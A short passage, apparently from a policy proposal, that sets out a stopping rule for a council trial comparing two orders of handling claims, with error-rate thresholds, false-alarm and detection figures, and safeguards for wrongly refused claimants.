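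The trial also needs a separate rule that can stop it sooner if it is causing harm. Suppose 8 in every 100 refusals are normally wrong, and reviewers check 100 refusals from each order every week. A rule to suspend an order when they find 18 or more errors would cause a false alarm in about one week in a thousand. But if the real error rate doubled to 16 in 100, the rule would suspend the order in only about one week in three. A lower limit would protect claimants sooner but interrupt the trial with more false alarms. The council should also set limits for delays and token entries, give someone outside the project the power to suspend the trial, and promise to reopen claims that were wrongly decided under either order.
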